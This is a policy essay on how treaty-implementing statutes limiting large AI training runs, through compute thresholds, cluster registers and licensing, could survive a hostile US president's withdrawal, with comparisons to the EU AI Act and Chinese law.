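In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would license the training of models above a compute threshold (they suggest 10^24 operations), the companies that do such training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

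In a stronger version, each country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before the organisation certified it. Governments are often slow to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each hopes another will bear the cost. If the bans were already law, punishment would be the default. A president who left the agreement would then face trade bans in other countries' laws, which he could not waive. But if an important market left, other members might drop their bans, and Trager and colleagues warn that a few such departures could start a cascade.

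*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, and members would update their registers of clusters every 90 days. Each member would also assign a domestic agency to police banned research and pass any laws needed to punish violators. The paper cites the 1998 chemical weapons act as one precedent for restricting private industry in this way.

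One proposed AI agreement has an exit clause that borrows the "extraordinary events" wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention but requires 12 months' notice instead of 90 days. During that year, the departing country would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on its AI hardware. Congress could order companies to surrender their chips if the United States withdrew, though the government would probably have to compensate the owners. But the president who had just left the agreement would be in charge of collecting the chips, and seems very unlikely to do so.

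Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses mainly on exit and recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members need time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building. This would suit a nervous government, but it would give Congress little time to pass a new law in response. Any protection would therefore have to be in the statute before the president gave notice.

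The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is an actual treaty, but it requires much less. It opened for signature in September 2024. Members must adopt or keep laws or other measures that give effect to its principles, but they have wide discretion over private companies. The convention doesn't cover national defence or limit computing power. A member can withdraw at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. The Biden administration signed the convention, but Congress has passed no act to implement it, so no implementing statute would remain if the United States withdrew.

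### The rules developers face now

Federal oversight of frontier models is mostly voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit new models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft called for 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The government and the companies then agreed on a framework for the reviews but kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Secrecy makes a voluntary rule even weaker, because outsiders can't tell when a company or the government has stopped following it.

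On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the accord's terms as telling companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Without that force, courts cannot hold a company to its promises under the accord.

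The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) lists the law's main parts as transparency requirements, safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on AI accountability. Neither the California nor the New York law requires a licence to train a model.

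A president cannot repeal state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but only Congress can override them by statute, which lawyers call pre-emption. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that pre-emption will take a bipartisan deal. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered one in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. It would set federal rules for frontier developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

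The sponsors, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, said that AI policy could be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it. Veto player theory supports this claim, since a law that both parties helped write should have defenders in most later Congresses. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. A Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to licensing. According to Fortune, it would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

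The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the model's developer to test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and some others to August 2028. It left the duties on developers of the largest models in place.

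| Rule | Legal form | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new models before release (June 2026) | Executive order and voluntary framework | The president; any company can decline to take part |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary commitment | The president or any signatory, each for itself |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State statutes | The state's legislature, usually with its governor; Congress, by pre-emption |
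| EU AI Act | EU regulation | The European Parliament and the member states' governments, on a proposal from the European Commission |
| Great American AI Act and AI Risk Evaluation Act | Proposals | Nobody needs to, since neither binds anyone |

### A licensing act after an exit

Suppose the United States joins an agreement with China and other countries to limit the training of large models. Congress passes an implementing act with four main clauses.

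- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations without a licence from the Commerce Department. Knowingly doing so is a crime.
- Anyone who owns a cluster of more than 1,000 advanced chips must register it and update the entry every 90 days.
- Inspectors from the agreement's international body may enter registered sites, with a warrant if the owner refuses.
- Commerce may raise or lower the 10^25 threshold.

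The register helps officials find runs that need a licence. If each chip averages 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 289 days to perform 10^25 operations. A smaller, unregistered cluster would take longer. The next president opposes the agreement, gives 12 months' notice and withdraws.

The licence requirement would stay in force because it does not depend on membership. The president could not cancel it, but he could tell Commerce to approve every application. This might be lawful if the act asked only for an "adequate" safety plan. Approving every application would also protect companies better than a promise not to prosecute. A later administration could charge a company that had trained without a licence, but it would struggle to charge one with a valid licence.

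Courts can review the grant of a licence much more easily than a decision not to prosecute. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let an existing radio station challenge the licence of a new competitor. An AI developer that had kept its models below the threshold could try to challenge a rival's licence on the same basis. This would require Congress to leave the act open to ordinary judicial review, which it did not do for most export control decisions.

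Registration would also survive withdrawal if Congress required it for the government's own use, unlike the reports under the chemical weapons act, which are for an international body. But a president could still undermine it by letting the registration form's approval expire. Federal paperwork law requires the White House budget office to approve most government forms, for three years at most, and people can generally ignore a form whose approval has lapsed. Courts have mostly refused to apply that protection to duties written into a statute, so Congress should put the duty to register, and the main items to report, in the act itself.

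Few people could sue if Commerce stopped collecting the data, unless the act entitled the public to some of it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that they said election law required a lobbying group to disclose. Publishing every cluster's address would be a security risk, but the act could require Commerce to publish quarterly totals for each company.

Withdrawal would weaken the inspection clause most. Foreign inspectors could keep coming during the notice period, unless the act let the president refuse them, but they would stop coming once it ended. Congress could prepare for this by giving American officials the same right of entry. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. If the president hired domestic inspectors, they could still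 check whether a company's register entries were true, but other countries would have to trust their findings.

The clause that lets Commerce move the threshold would survive withdrawal, and it is the most dangerous one in the act. If Commerce raised the threshold to 10^28, a cluster of 100,000 of the same chips would take almost eight years to reach it. The licence requirement would then cover hardly anyone, even though Congress had not repealed it. Opponents could challenge the new rule in court, especially if Commerce had skipped public comment. It would be odd for Commerce to claim the foreign affairs exemption from public comment for a domestic licensing rule after the country had left the agreement. But if the act set no standard for choosing the threshold, judges would probably accept any reasonable explanation.

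| Clause | On paper after the exit | What the president can stop | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence above 10^25 operations | In force | Refusals and prosecutions | A competitor, over a licence; probably nobody, over a failure to prosecute |
| Register of clusters | In force, though the data no longer goes abroad | Collection and checking | People entitled to any figures the act makes public |
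| Foreign inspections | In force but unusable | All of them, by leaving | Probably nobody |
| Power to move the threshold | In force | Most licensing, by raising the number | Competitors, over the reasons for the change |

### Testing the safeguards

Congress could fix the worst weakness with a small change, by letting the Commerce Department raise the threshold only while the United States belongs to the AI agreement. The chemical weapons act instead makes inspections of companies depend on membership. Under the AI act, a president who withdrew would lose the easiest way to loosen the rule, which might also make withdrawal less attractive.

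The main objection is that a fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.6 × 10^23 in four years, and nobody will need a licence to train it. Finke notes for the same reason that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, while Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust their threshold over time. A threshold that only Congress can change therefore seems a poor choice, but Congress could restrict increases alone. Commerce could lower the threshold whenever the evidence justified it, and at most double it each year while the country remained a member. A president could then raise it at most sixteenfold over a four-year term, to 1.6 × 10^26, and a successor could lower it again without a new law. Dangerous smaller models could still go unlicensed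 if a president refused to lower the threshold.

Criminal penalties would outlast a hostile president more reliably if Congress doubled the usual five-year statute of limitations. Prosecutors could then charge a company for an illegal training run on the first day of a two-term presidency until two years after that presidency ended. Fines would also have to be large. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be a small expense for a company that spent hundreds of millions on a training run.

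If the act imposed mandatory duties, a court could order Commerce to publish its quarterly totals or decide an application by a deadline, but the duties would do little to stop an inspector from visiting every site without asking any questions.

Standing rules would again limit private suits. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), someone who only feared superintelligence would probably fail to show a concrete harm, while a developer that had lost business to an unlicensed rival would have a better chance.

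Congress could also copy the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money recovered. An engineer who saw an unlicensed training run could start a case without waiting for a prosecutor. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that people suing under the False Claims Act have standing, because the government in effect assigns them part of its claim. But the Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss these suits, and a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that they unconstitutionally bypass the president's control of law enforcement. Scher and colleagues would instead require members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, which is useful to a foreign government but wouldn't get an American law enforced.

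State law would give the licence requirement a second enforcer. California could adopt the same threshold, write out its own definitions and have a state official enforce the rule. A president could not dismiss that official or pardon state offences. A president could argue that the state was interfering with foreign policy, the ground on which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance in 2003. But in 2020 a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to California's emissions-trading agreement with Quebec, and a domestic safety rule with no foreign partner should be easier to defend than that agreement.

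AI companies will probably want Congress to pre-empt state AI laws in return for their support for a federal licence. Congress could agree on the condition that the federal system keeps working. If Commerce stopped issuing licences, or raised the threshold beyond the permitted limit, the states would get their powers back. Companies that want to avoid fifty different state laws would then have a reason to defend the federal one. The three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act gives them no such reason, because it ends on a set date whether or not the federal system is working.

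### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Moving licensing from Commerce to an independent commission is no longer the obvious safeguard it was until recently. For decades Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss members of such commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving such a reason. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

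The decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruled a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the trade commission "unquestionably exercises executive power", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), and must therefore answer to the president. An AI commission that issued licences and punished violators would almost certainly count as executive too. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Congress could try to model an AI commission on the Federal Reserve, but the commission would lack the Federal Reserve's history and its role in setting interest rates.

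A commission might still slow a president down, because the act bans large training runs that the commission has not licensed. If the president dismissed all the commissioners, nobody could grant a licence until the Senate confirmed replacements, since the federal law on temporary appointments generally does not cover members of independent commissions. An empty commission would also be unable to punish anyone, so the design protects the licence requirement better than it protects enforcement. A president could get around the licence requirement by keeping the commissioners and threatening to dismiss those who refused licences.

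### If rivals exceed the limits

Many senators would refuse to bind American companies while China was free to train larger models. A clause that relaxed the limits in that case could win their votes, but it would need to be narrower than the one in the 1992 law on nuclear tests. It could raise the limits only to the level a named rival had reached, and the increase could expire after six months unless Congress voted to continue it.

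Someone would have to decide whether the rival had exceeded the limit. Leaving the agreement would make that harder, because the United States would lose access to the international inspectors' findings. It would have to rely on its own intelligence, which the president controls and courts rarely question, so a president who wanted to lift the limits could exaggerate weak evidence. Requiring Congress to approve the finding before the threshold moved would prevent this, but the delay could matter, because Finke estimates that a rival might build a frontier data centre in about four months. A compromise would let the president move the threshold immediately for 60 days and require a vote in Congress after that.

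### What a statute can bind in the EU and China

EU laws are unusually hard for a single leader to undo. Changing the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of at least 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the EU joined an AI agreement and later left it, the Act would stay in force until the Commission, the Parliament and that majority of states agreed to change it. A national government would have to leave the EU, as Britain did, to escape the Act.

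These vetoes did not prevent the delays of 2026, because the institutions that could have blocked the delays agreed that companies needed more time. The Act also lets the Commission change the 10^25 compute threshold on its own unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so those rules depend on one enforcer, as the American act in the example does.

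In China, leaving an important treaty requires a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. On paper, this is stricter than American practice. But the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the government, so in Tsebelis's terms there is one veto player. The leadership could leave an AI agreement and repeal the implementing law on the same day. Chinese law also bars people from suing the government over acts of state in foreign affairs.

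A Chinese statute can still bind everyone below the national leadership. Provinces compete for investment and may be tempted to ignore unlicensed data centres. A national law would let central regulators punish both the provinces and the companies involved. This would improve compliance while the leadership supported the agreement, but it would do little once that support ended, because the same regulators would take new orders. China's present rules for chatbots are even easier to change, because ministries and other agencies issued them as administrative measures.

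Commercial interests may keep China to a rule more reliably than its legislature can. Trager and colleagues cite a Chinese aviation law that recognised foreign pilots' licences only if they met the minimum standards of the UN's aviation agency. China has kept to shared standards in aviation, where its airlines want access to foreign airports. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would use the same incentive for AI, though a government that believed it could soon build superintelligence might accept the loss of trade.

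American senators could fairly object that a durable statute would bind the United States to the agreement more firmly than China's law would bind China. Scher and colleagues mention ways to bind both countries without relying on either legislature. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its large clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running, or countries could place important hardware in third countries that would seize it after a withdrawal. These measures could restrain a president more effectively than an implementing act because they would not depend on his officials. But Scher and colleagues left them out of their main draft, and engineers would have to make them secure against the governments that own the chips.
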